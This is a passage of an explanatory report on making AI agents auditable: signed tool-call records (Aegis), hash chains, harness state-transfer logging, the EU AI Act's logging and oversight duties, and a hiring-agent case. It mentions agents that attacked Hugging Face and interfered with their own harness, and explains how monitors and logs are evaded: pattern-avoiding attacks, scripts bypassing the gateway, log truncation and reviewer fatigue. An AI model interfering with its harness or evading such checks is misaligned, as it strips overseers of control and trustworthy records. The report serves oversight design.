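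Information Age reported in October that OpenAI was also using its own models to review about 50 petabytes of old records for similar incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. By then the company had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned to inform people even when it had only partial information. The Australian government was considering a law requiring companies to report such incidents, and Kwon said OpenAI would welcome one.

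## Auditable Agents: signed records made before the action

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack worked from transcripts that lacked timestamps, ended early and sometimes contained false entries. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* that developers should prepare for such investigations when they build an agent. The paper proposes one layer of software that checks each tool call before it runs, holds risky calls for a person to review and writes a signed record of the decision.

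The paper's main example is a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. The company has to establish what happened, whether the agent broke a rule and who was responsible.

### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues set out five conditions that a record must meet to support a verdict. For the email, they would work like this:

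- Action recoverability: The record includes every action that matters, in enough detail to reconstruct it. An entry showing only that the agent called `send_email` would not be enough, because the investigator also needs the recipient and the text.
- Lifecycle coverage: The record covers the whole run, including failed attempts. Suppose a policy check blocked the agent's first email, the agent changed the text, and a person approved the second version. If the log held only the database query and the sent email, nobody could tell whether the agent had sent an ordinary message or found a way around a block.
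- Policy checkability: Software can decide from the record whether the agent followed a rule, such as "a person must approve any email that contains customer data".
- Responsibility attribution: The record links the action to everyone and everything that contributed to it. If one agent asked another to write the email, a log that named only the second agent could put the blame in the wrong place.
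- Evidence integrity: Nobody can change the record without leaving signs of it. Otherwise, an employee who had approved the email could later turn the approval into a refusal.

Nian and colleagues propose two measures for each condition. For recoverable actions, the first is the share of actions that appear in the log, and the second is the share of necessary details that are preserved for those actions. If a run had four important actions and three appear in the log, the first score is 75%. If each of those three entries has half the details an investigator needs, the second score is 50%. A log that lists every action but stores only the tools' names would score 100% on the first measure and close to zero on the second.

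An operator can calculate the first score only if it knows how many actions actually took place, and it can't get that number from the log. METR could estimate what its transcripts were missing because the agents' message board was a separate record, which most companies won't have. Nian and colleagues also let each operator choose what scores are good enough, so two companies could both call their agents auditable and keep very different logs.

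### Why one missing field can make a rule undecidable

Suppose the company's log stores the time, tool, recipient and full text of every call but has no field for approvals. In one run, an employee approves the email and the agent sends it. In another, the agent sends the same email at the same time without anyone's approval.

The software writes identical logs for the two runs, so any method of checking the logs must give the same answer for both. But the agent followed the approval rule in only one run, so an answer of "complied" or "violated" will be wrong for one of them. Logging more events doesn't help if none of them shows the approval, because the logs will still be identical.

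Nian and colleagues therefore allow a third verdict, "undecidable". Let *F* be the set of fields a rule needs, and let *R*₁ to *R*ₙ be the sets of fields that the log holds about each relevant step. The rule is decidable only if

*F* ⊆ *R*₁ ∪ *R*₂ ∪ … ∪ *R*ₙ

The condition requires every field the rule needs to appear somewhere in the relevant records. If approval is in *F* but in none of the sets on the right, the condition fails. Nian and colleagues concede that this is "not a deep result", but it means developers should decide which rules they will need to check before they choose what to log.

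The argument holds only if nothing else in the log reveals the approval. A stored message in which the employee wrote "yes, send it" would distinguish the two runs. If the harness cannot send an email without approval, the sent email is evidence that someone approved it, but the investigator must know from another source that the harness was working properly. Even a log with the field may not answer the question, since an approval recorded for Monday's email doesn't show whether anyone approved Tuesday's.

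Checks without the third verdict rely on guesswork, which is why the monitor that Kekatos and colleagues tested flagged legitimate actions when the recordings contained no approvals.

### The 617 security findings

Nian and colleagues use a scan of the code of six well-known open-source agent projects to argue that today's agents fall short. The scanner reported 617 security weaknesses and rated 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it.

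These findings are only a proxy for auditability, as Nian and colleagues acknowledge. A tool may log every call in full or log nothing, whether it is carefully secured or accepts unchecked input. The raw count probably also includes false alarms, since only 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest confidence category. The researchers also ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, and automatic sorting classed 615 of its 680 findings as probably false, mostly because OpenClaw trusts its extensions by design. Counting how many projects record approvals or protect their logs from changes would be more informative.

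### Aegis: checking a call and signing the record

The evidence that such a layer is practical comes from Aegis, an open-source program that Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe. Two of the three also wrote *Auditable Agents*. In one of their examples, a customer-support agent tries to send an email containing a customer's Social Security number and card number. Aegis handles the call in these steps:

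1. Intercept: Aegis adds code to the software library that the agent uses to communicate with the model. When the model's reply contains a tool call, this code pauses the agent and sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate program, the gateway.
2. Extract: The gateway collects all the text in the arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep. If there is more than it can collect, it marks the call as suspicious.
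3. Scan: It compares the text with 22 patterns for threats such as database attacks, dangerous shell commands and leaks of personal data. Here it finds an email address, a Social Security number and a card number, and rates the risk as high.
4. Decide: The gateway blocks calls that violate the operator's rules, holds other high-risk calls for a person and allows the rest. It holds this email.
5. Ask: A reviewer sees the tool's name, the full arguments and the reasons for the warning, and then allows or blocks the call. The agent cannot run tools or contact the model in the meantime.
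6. Record: Aegis signs a record of the call and links it to the previous record.

The agent waits up to five minutes for the reviewer. Yuan and colleagues don't say what happens if nobody answers in that time, though refusing the call would be the safe choice.

The gateway's reply already includes an identifier for the record, so Aegis apparently stores the decision before the email goes out. An OpenTelemetry span normally reaches storage only after the call has ended. The result of the call still has to be added to the Aegis record later, because nobody can know beforehand whether the mail service will accept the message.

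### What the tests of Aegis show

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a set that Yuan and colleagues compiled. It wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Over 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. Users would hardly notice this, since a model often takes 1 to 30 seconds to reply. But the timing test ran on a local setup, and a gateway in another data centre would add more delay. A held call also has to wait for a person.

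The perfect score on attacks is weak evidence of how Aegis would do against a determined attacker. Yuan and colleagues based the attacks on published techniques, which the scanner's patterns are written to match. Only two of the 48 attacks tried to smuggle data out, the category closest to the email example. An email that revealed a customer's illness or the terms of a contract in ordinary prose would probably match none of the 22 patterns. An attacker can also read the patterns in the public code and write something that avoids them.

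All six false alarms were legitimate database queries that contained the word OR, which is common in database attacks. An operator could make an exception for such queries, but even a 1.2% false-alarm rate can overwhelm reviewers. If one call in 10,000 is dangerous and Aegis holds 1.2% of the harmless ones, reviewers will see about 120 false alarms for every dangerous call. Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts suggests that many reviewers may approve the dangerous call too.

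Aegis also can't check actions that bypass its code. If a command starts a Python script that sends an email directly, Aegis checks only the command. Yuan and colleagues exclude such cases from the threats Aegis is meant to stop. An operator can reduce the risk by giving the email password only to a tool that Aegis controls.

Nian and colleagues judge that Aegis directly supports four of the five conditions. It only partly supports the fifth, responsibility attribution, because its records identify the calling agent and the session but not the full chain of people and agents behind the request. This is the developers' assessment of their own tool, and they have not yet completed an audit of one system from incident to verdict.

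### How a hash chain exposes a change

Aegis protects its records with hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text, and for a good hash function such as SHA-256 nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. In a hash chain, each record's hash covers both its own content and the hash of the record before it:

*h*ₙ = SHA-256(record *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Suppose the agent's log contains three records. The hashes here are invented and shortened to four characters:

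| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads a customer's file | None | `7c1e` |
| 2 | Kim refuses the email | `7c1e` | `b290` |
| 3 | Agent sends the email | `b290` | `41fa` |

If someone changes "refuses" to "approves" in record 2 to make the email look authorised, an auditor who recalculates that record's hash will get `d853`, which doesn't match the stored `b290`.

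The person could also replace the stored hash with `d853`, but record 3 would still list `b290` as the previous hash. Correcting that changes the content of record 3, so its hash changes from `41fa` to, say, `9e07`. To hide the change, the person has to recalculate every hash from record 2 to the end of the log. The formula is public, so anyone who can edit the whole log can do this, and the new chain will pass every internal check. But an auditor who had kept a copy of `41fa` would see that the log now ends in `9e07`.

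Signatures make the forgery harder. The signer creates a signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Aegis signs each hash, so a person without the secret key can't create valid replacements. But a company that holds the key can still rewrite its own log and sign it again. Nian and colleagues rank protection on four levels: none, append-only (new entries only), hash-chained and signed. Their scale has no level for a copy held by an outsider, which would protect better against a dishonest company than a signature made with the company's own key.

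A chain also protects only the fields that go into the hash. The code that Yuan and colleagues published hashes the record's identifier, the agent, the tool call, the time and the previous hash, but not the reviewer or the decision. If the running software follows this code, someone could change Kim's refusal to an approval without breaking the chain. Adding those two fields to the hash would fix the problem.

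Chaining records takes very little time. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes another system that checks tool calls before they run, reports that writing a hash-chained record of each decision takes 0.73 microseconds. Most of the 8.3 milliseconds that Aegis adds must therefore come from other work, such as sending the call to the gateway and scanning it.

### What a chain cannot prove

A valid chain doesn't show that the log is complete. If the software never recorded an email, the records before and after it still form a valid chain.

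A valid chain also does not show that its records are true. If a faulty harness records an approval that nobody gave, the chain will preserve the false entry just as it would a true one. The false entries in the transcripts of OpenAI's agents were of this kind.

Someone can also cut off the end of a chain. If they delete record 3, the first two records still match, and the log appears to end with Kim's refusal. An auditor who holds a copy of the hash `41fa` will notice that a later record is missing, but can't tell from the hash what the record contained. The copy doesn't protect records made after it, so a busy system has to send out its latest hash often. It also doesn't help detect events that were never recorded or entries that were false when written.

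Nian and colleagues base this part of their proposal on Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). Crosby and Wallach assume that nobody can trust the computer that keeps the log, since it might delete events or show different versions of the log to different auditors. The programs that submit events therefore pass each signed summary of the log to outside auditors immediately. The auditors compare these summaries and demand proof that each new version of the log contains everything in the previous one, because tampering goes undiscovered if no auditor checks.

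Checking a plain hash chain is slow because the auditor has to go through every record between two points. Crosby and Wallach arrange the hashes in a tree instead. The software hashes each record, then hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains at the top. With four records, an auditor checking record 2 needs only the hash of record 1 and the combined hash of records 3 and 4 to recalculate the top hash. To prove that a log of 80 million events contains a particular event, a plain chain might need 800 megabytes of data, while their tree needed 3 kilobytes. Certificate Transparency, a system for publicly logging websites' security certificates, uses the same kind of tree (Nordberg, 2014, *Auditable logs?*).

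Permanent records can create a privacy problem. Aegis might stop a Social Security number from leaving the company in an email and then store it in a log that nobody can edit. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping sensitive text in a separate store with restricted access and putting only its hash in the chain. The company can then delete the text without breaking the chain. An ordinary hash would not hide a Social Security number, because there are at most a billion possible numbers and a computer can quickly try them all. A keyed hash, which nobody can calculate without a secret key, prevents this.

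### Recording what happens inside the harness

Even a complete and accurate record of a tool call may not show why the agent made it. Suppose an employee tells the agent never to include account numbers in emails. The harness later shortens the conversation and drops the instruction. The agent then drafts an email with an account number in it, and a reviewer who never saw the instruction approves it. Aegis would record the email and the approval correctly, but its log would not show that the instruction had been dropped.

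In November 2026, Shah and Kathrotia proposed making a hash-chained record each time the harness moves information from one place to another. They call these moves state transfers and identify eight kinds:

- The agent reads something from outside, such as a web page.
- The harness assembles a prompt.
- The harness shortens the conversation.
- The agent saves something to long-term memory.
- The harness merges older memories.
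- The agent takes an action.
- The harness rolls back the agent's work.
- The agent hands a task to another agent.

Aegis covers only the sixth. The proposed records also include the source of each piece of information and how far to trust it, so an investigator can trace a sentence from a web page into the agent's memory and, weeks later, into an email.

When a conversation is shortened, the harness would keep a list of the user's restrictions and record which ones remained. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which shortening methods kept only 17% of users' restrictions on average. Such a record could have confirmed or ruled out Summer Yue's theory that her OpenClaw agent lost her instruction when its conversation was shortened.

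Rollbacks can also fail when the server that runs the model still holds temporary data from the abandoned work after the harness has restored the files and the conversation. In 25 of 63 cases in other tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, this leftover data changed a decision it should not have affected. Neither the tool calls nor the visible conversation would show why the decision changed.

Shah and Kathrotia tested whether the records from the faulty runs in their experiment could be used to find the step where each problem began. The full records were enough to find it in 98.3% of those runs, compared with 16.7% for a log of tool calls alone. Without the links showing where information came from, the score fell to 48.3%. These scores also depend on which faults the researchers chose, but the drop suggests that an investigator needs these links more than any other addition to the log.

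Some of the checks need a language model, for example to decide whether a summary still expresses a restriction in different words, and an attacker could try to mislead that model. The proposal also assumes that the agent can't modify the harness, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face had learned to interfere with theirs. Shah and Kathrotia advise developers to record tool calls and approvals first and add the other records in stages, so a system like Aegis would be a reasonable place to start.

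### Recovering responsibility when the log is missing

Nian and colleagues suggest that developers publish an "Auditability Card", a short statement of how their system meets the five conditions and what happens if its logs are missing. Their sample card for Aegis states that Aegis has no built-in way to recover from missing logs. This limitation could easily matter in the email case, for instance if someone copied the message into a customer-service system that discarded the record of which agents wrote it.

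*When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to recover some of that information from the text itself. A language model generates one token at a time and gives each possible next token a score. The method slightly adjusts these scores using a secret key that is different for each agent. The change is too small for a reader to notice, but it makes certain tokens a little more common over a long passage. An auditor with all the keys tests which one best fits each stretch of text and looks for the points where the best fit changes from one agent's key to another's.

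In teams of four to six agents, the method assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. This could help the company find out which agent wrote the paragraph that disclosed the information.

Identifying which agent caused a failure was much harder. On recordings from the Who&When benchmark with the agents' names removed, the method identified the right agent in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, while other methods did so in at most 4.2%. *Auditable Agents* presents this as evidence that some accountability remains possible without logs. But random guessing among the named agents scored about 21% on the original benchmark, so the recovered names may have had little practical use.

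The method also works only if every agent used its key when it wrote the text, so a company has to set it up before anything goes wrong. Heavy editing by a person would probably weaken the signal. Even when the method works perfectly, it identifies which agent wrote the text but not what the agents did. The text of the email can't show whether Kim approved it, and if nobody recorded Kim's decision and it left no other trace, no later analysis can recover it.

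## The EU AI Act: separate duties to keep logs and to provide human oversight

Aegis is a single program that holds a risky call for a reviewer and signs a record of the decision. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, sets separate requirements for logging and oversight, and meeting one does not excuse failing the other. Certain AI systems must keep automatic logs, and people must be able to oversee those systems while they are in use.

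### Which agents the duties cover

Both duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as selecting job applicants, grading students and deciding who can get credit. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. General coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex are probably not high-risk, because writing software is on neither list. One could become high-risk if an employer adapted it to rank job applicants, and the employer might then take on the provider's duties.

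The Replit and OpenClaw agents would probably fall outside these duties too, since one was building a business app and the other was tidying an inbox. The Act also excludes people who use AI for purely personal activities from its definition of "deployers", those who use a system under their own authority.

The duties have not yet started for the systems they cover. They were due to begin for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. As of 1 September 2026, the new start dates were 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

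### What the logs are for

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log has to include events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may become a risk or undergo a substantial change that the provider's original assessment didn't foresee
- helping the provider monitor the system after its release
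- helping the deployer monitor it in use

Article 12 lists specific log fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* explains that, for other systems, what to log depends on the risk assessment and the intended purpose. Two providers of similar agents could therefore keep quite different logs.

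Article 12 doesn't explicitly require tamper-evident records either. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe regulators as converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. Their report on managing the risks of agents was published with the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement of AI safety research priorities. They may be right about where guidance is heading, but Article 12 requires less than they describe.

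Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the company's own control.

Technical standards should eventually make the logging duty more specific. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, sets out common capabilities and a model for organising the information. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that it had reached its final draft by June 2026, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed it as a final draft in September. In January, iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gave June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European version. A companion European standard, described in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, went out for comment in May 2026 and is planned for publication in May 2027. If both are published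 on time, providers of Annex III systems will have about six months to adapt, so they would be wise to start from the drafts.

### Oversight without approval of every action

Article 14, in the European Commission's text as amended to 27 July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

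- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

Human oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action. Its closest requirement is a rule for remote biometric identification, which bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

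People often cannot press a stop button in time to prevent a fast action, so a provider would probably need confirmation points for at least some actions, although the Act does not require a particular method.

Logging does not replace these controls. An agent that records every action could satisfy Article 12 and still fail Article 14 if it has no working stop control. Article 12 also requires logs even when the agent has an attentive supervisor and a working stop button.

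The rule on automation bias is also fairly modest. People can know their attention is slipping and still click "allow", as some developers admitted in interviews with Salerno and colleagues. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how often reviewers catch a mistake.

### An agent that screens job applicants

Suppose a logistics company receives 400 applications for a warehouse manager job. It uses a screening agent from a software vendor, so the vendor is the provider and the company is the deployer. The agent reads each CV, checks safety certificates with an outside service and ranks the applicants. It proposes 20 people for interview and 380 for rejection. One of the 380, Ines, meets every requirement, but the agent treated the four years she spent running her family's farm as unemployment.

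A useful log would include these events:

| Event | What to record | What an investigator could find out |
|---|---|---|
| The company sets up the search | Job criteria, instructions and model version | Whether a later change altered the ranking |
| The agent reads an application | Applicant's identifier, version of the CV and time | Whether the agent opened Ines's full CV |
| The agent checks a certificate | The request and the reply | Whether the outside service returned an error |
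| The agent scores an applicant | Score on each criterion and overall rank | Which criterion lowered Ines's score |
| A recruiter reviews the result | Name, time, what the screen showed and the decision | Whether a person had Ines's application on screen |
| The harness sends a message | Recipient, text and time | What Ines was told, and when |

Most of these events fit the purposes in Article 12, but it is less certain that the recruiter's review does. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for compliance when people and AI work together on high-risk decisions, because many failures come from how people delegate and oversee the work. This is good advice for designing a log, but a debatable reading of the law. Article 12 explicitly requires logs to name the human reviewers for biometric systems, which suggests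 that its drafters did not mean to require this for every system.

The company has practical reasons to record the review anyway. The law firm DLA Piper recommends recording and analysing overrides. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that an organisation chart doesn't prove oversight. The company should be able to show who reviews the agent's work, what they are authorised to decide, what prompts them to step in and what happened when the agent behaved abnormally.

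The best time to intervene is after the agent has ranked the applicants and before any rejection goes out. If the harness holds the 380 messages, a recruiter can open Ines's application, notice the mistake and add her to the shortlist. Once her rejection has gone out, the company can still apologise and invite her, but she may have accepted another job. A stop button helps if the recruiter notices a problem after 150 messages. A safe halt would leave the other 230 applicants undecided rather than reject them automatically.

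Reading all 400 applications for one minute each would take six hours and 40 minutes, which would cancel much of the benefit of using an agent. The recruiter could instead read the shortlist and a random sample of 20 rejections. If the agent had wrongly rejected 38 of the 380 people, the sample would include at least one of them nearly nine times in ten, but it would include Ines only about 5% of the time. Sampling therefore works well for finding a widespread fault but poorly for protecting one person. Asking the agent to flag every career break for review would help Ines more, provided someone had thought of career breaks in advance.

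Ines might also find the mistake herself. According to the European Commission's summary of Article 26, deployers must inform people who are subject to AI-assisted decisions. Bengio and colleagues point to Article 86, which gives affected people a right to an explanation of the main elements of a decision. A log that contained only her final score would be little help in preparing that explanation.

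### Singapore's guidance on checkpoints

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is more specific about when an agent should wait. IMDA, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, wrote it as guidance for organisations that use agents. It recommends human approval in four kinds of situation, which are easy to apply to the screening agent:

- High-stakes decisions, such as choosing whom to hire.
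- Irreversible actions, which include sending messages such as the 380 rejections.
- Unusual behaviour, for example if the agent opens the payroll database.
- Limits set by users, such as a recruiter's request to see every applicant with a career break.

One of IMDA's case studies describes X0PA, a company whose AI recruitment agents leave shortlisting and final selection to people. X0PA also trains recruiters to look for typical errors, such as misreading a career path like Ines's.

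IMDA recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear, and a written reason for decisions about high-risk actions. If no reviewer is available, the software should refuse the action by default. But short requests can leave out something important. In another case study, Tencent's coding agent explains a database backup command in plain language and calls it a "read-only operation". The command doesn't change the database, but it saves the backup under the day's date and would overwrite any earlier backup with the same name, so the user needs to see both the command and the explanation.

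To detect automation bias, IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change the agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low override rate is as ambiguous as Claude Code's high approval rate. Short response times are also ambiguous, since an experienced recruiter may decide quickly and well. A company could get better evidence by planting a few applications with known errors, as Anthropic planted dangerous commands in its experiment, and counting how many the recruiters catch.

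Bengio and colleagues go further and say that approving each action is impossible once agents carry out long chains of steps. They cite Microsoft's argument that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person, and warnings from Perplexity and Anthropic about approval fatigue. They also cite Google DeepMind's work on attacks designed to wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. The companies have a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but their claims aren't the only support for the conclusion. Full review is burdensome even for 400 job applications, and an agent may take several actions for each one.

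The report proposes relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. That makes sense if the evidence comes from similar cases. But if a screening agent has handled thousands of conventional CVs correctly, that is very little evidence of how it treats someone like Ines. Changing the model can also make the old evidence out of date, so IMDA recommends a new review after important changes.

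### Cost, privacy and logs split between companies

Logging every model call and reasoning step can be expensive, as Srikumar and Nguyen argue, but a selective log for the screening agent would be small. Six events for each of 400 applicants would take up about 1.3 megabytes at 524 bytes per event, the average record size that Shah and Kathrotia measured. Storing the full text of every CV, prompt and reply would take far more space, and having people or software examine it all would cost more than storing it.

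Srikumar and Nguyen answer the cost objection by proposing to spend most on the riskiest work. Their example is Anthropic's classifiers, which check models' outputs for policy violations. Anthropic cut the extra computation these require from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more intensive one only on what the first flagged. An agent's actions may be harder to check this way, because a harmful sequence can consist of steps that each look ordinary. Srikumar and Nguyen also mention that network engineers save money by recording perhaps one packet of data in a thousand, but a hiring log sampled at that rate would most likely contain none of the 400 applicants.

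Privacy is a more serious objection for this agent, because its log could contain hundreds of people's work histories. The six-month minimum does not apply where other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Srikumar and Nguyen want any common log format to specify from the start what companies record, who can read it and how long they keep it. Storing the CVs separately, with restricted access, would help, as it does for other sensitive log content. But if the company deleted the CVs too early, an investigator who saw Ines's low score could not tell that it was a mistake.

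Split custody is the hardest of the three problems. The vendor may hold the model's replies, the employer the recruiter's decisions, and the certificate service its own record of each lookup. Because Articles 19 and 26 cover only logs under a company's control, neither the vendor nor the employer has to keep the certificate service's records. Each company could meet its duty without anyone having the whole history, which would fall short of the conditions Nian and colleagues set for an audit.

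IMDA advises organisations to ask outside suppliers for logs of tool calls and access, and to restrict what the agent can do if a supplier can't provide them. Bengio and colleagues make whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping the trail coherent. Srikumar and Nguyen propose a shared format, which would make the records easier to combine but wouldn't oblige anyone to hand them over. For an employer buying a screening agent now, the most useful step is probably a contract that guarantees access to the vendor's logs. The employer also needs to test that access, since IAPP finds that companies with retention policies often can't show that the policies cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

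Some critics would rather limit what agents can do than monitor them. Srikumar and Nguyen agree that limits matter, but point out that they work only against failures someone has predicted. Taking away the screening agent's ability to send email would stop it from rejecting Ines without a recruiter's involvement, but would not reveal that it had misread her years on the farm.
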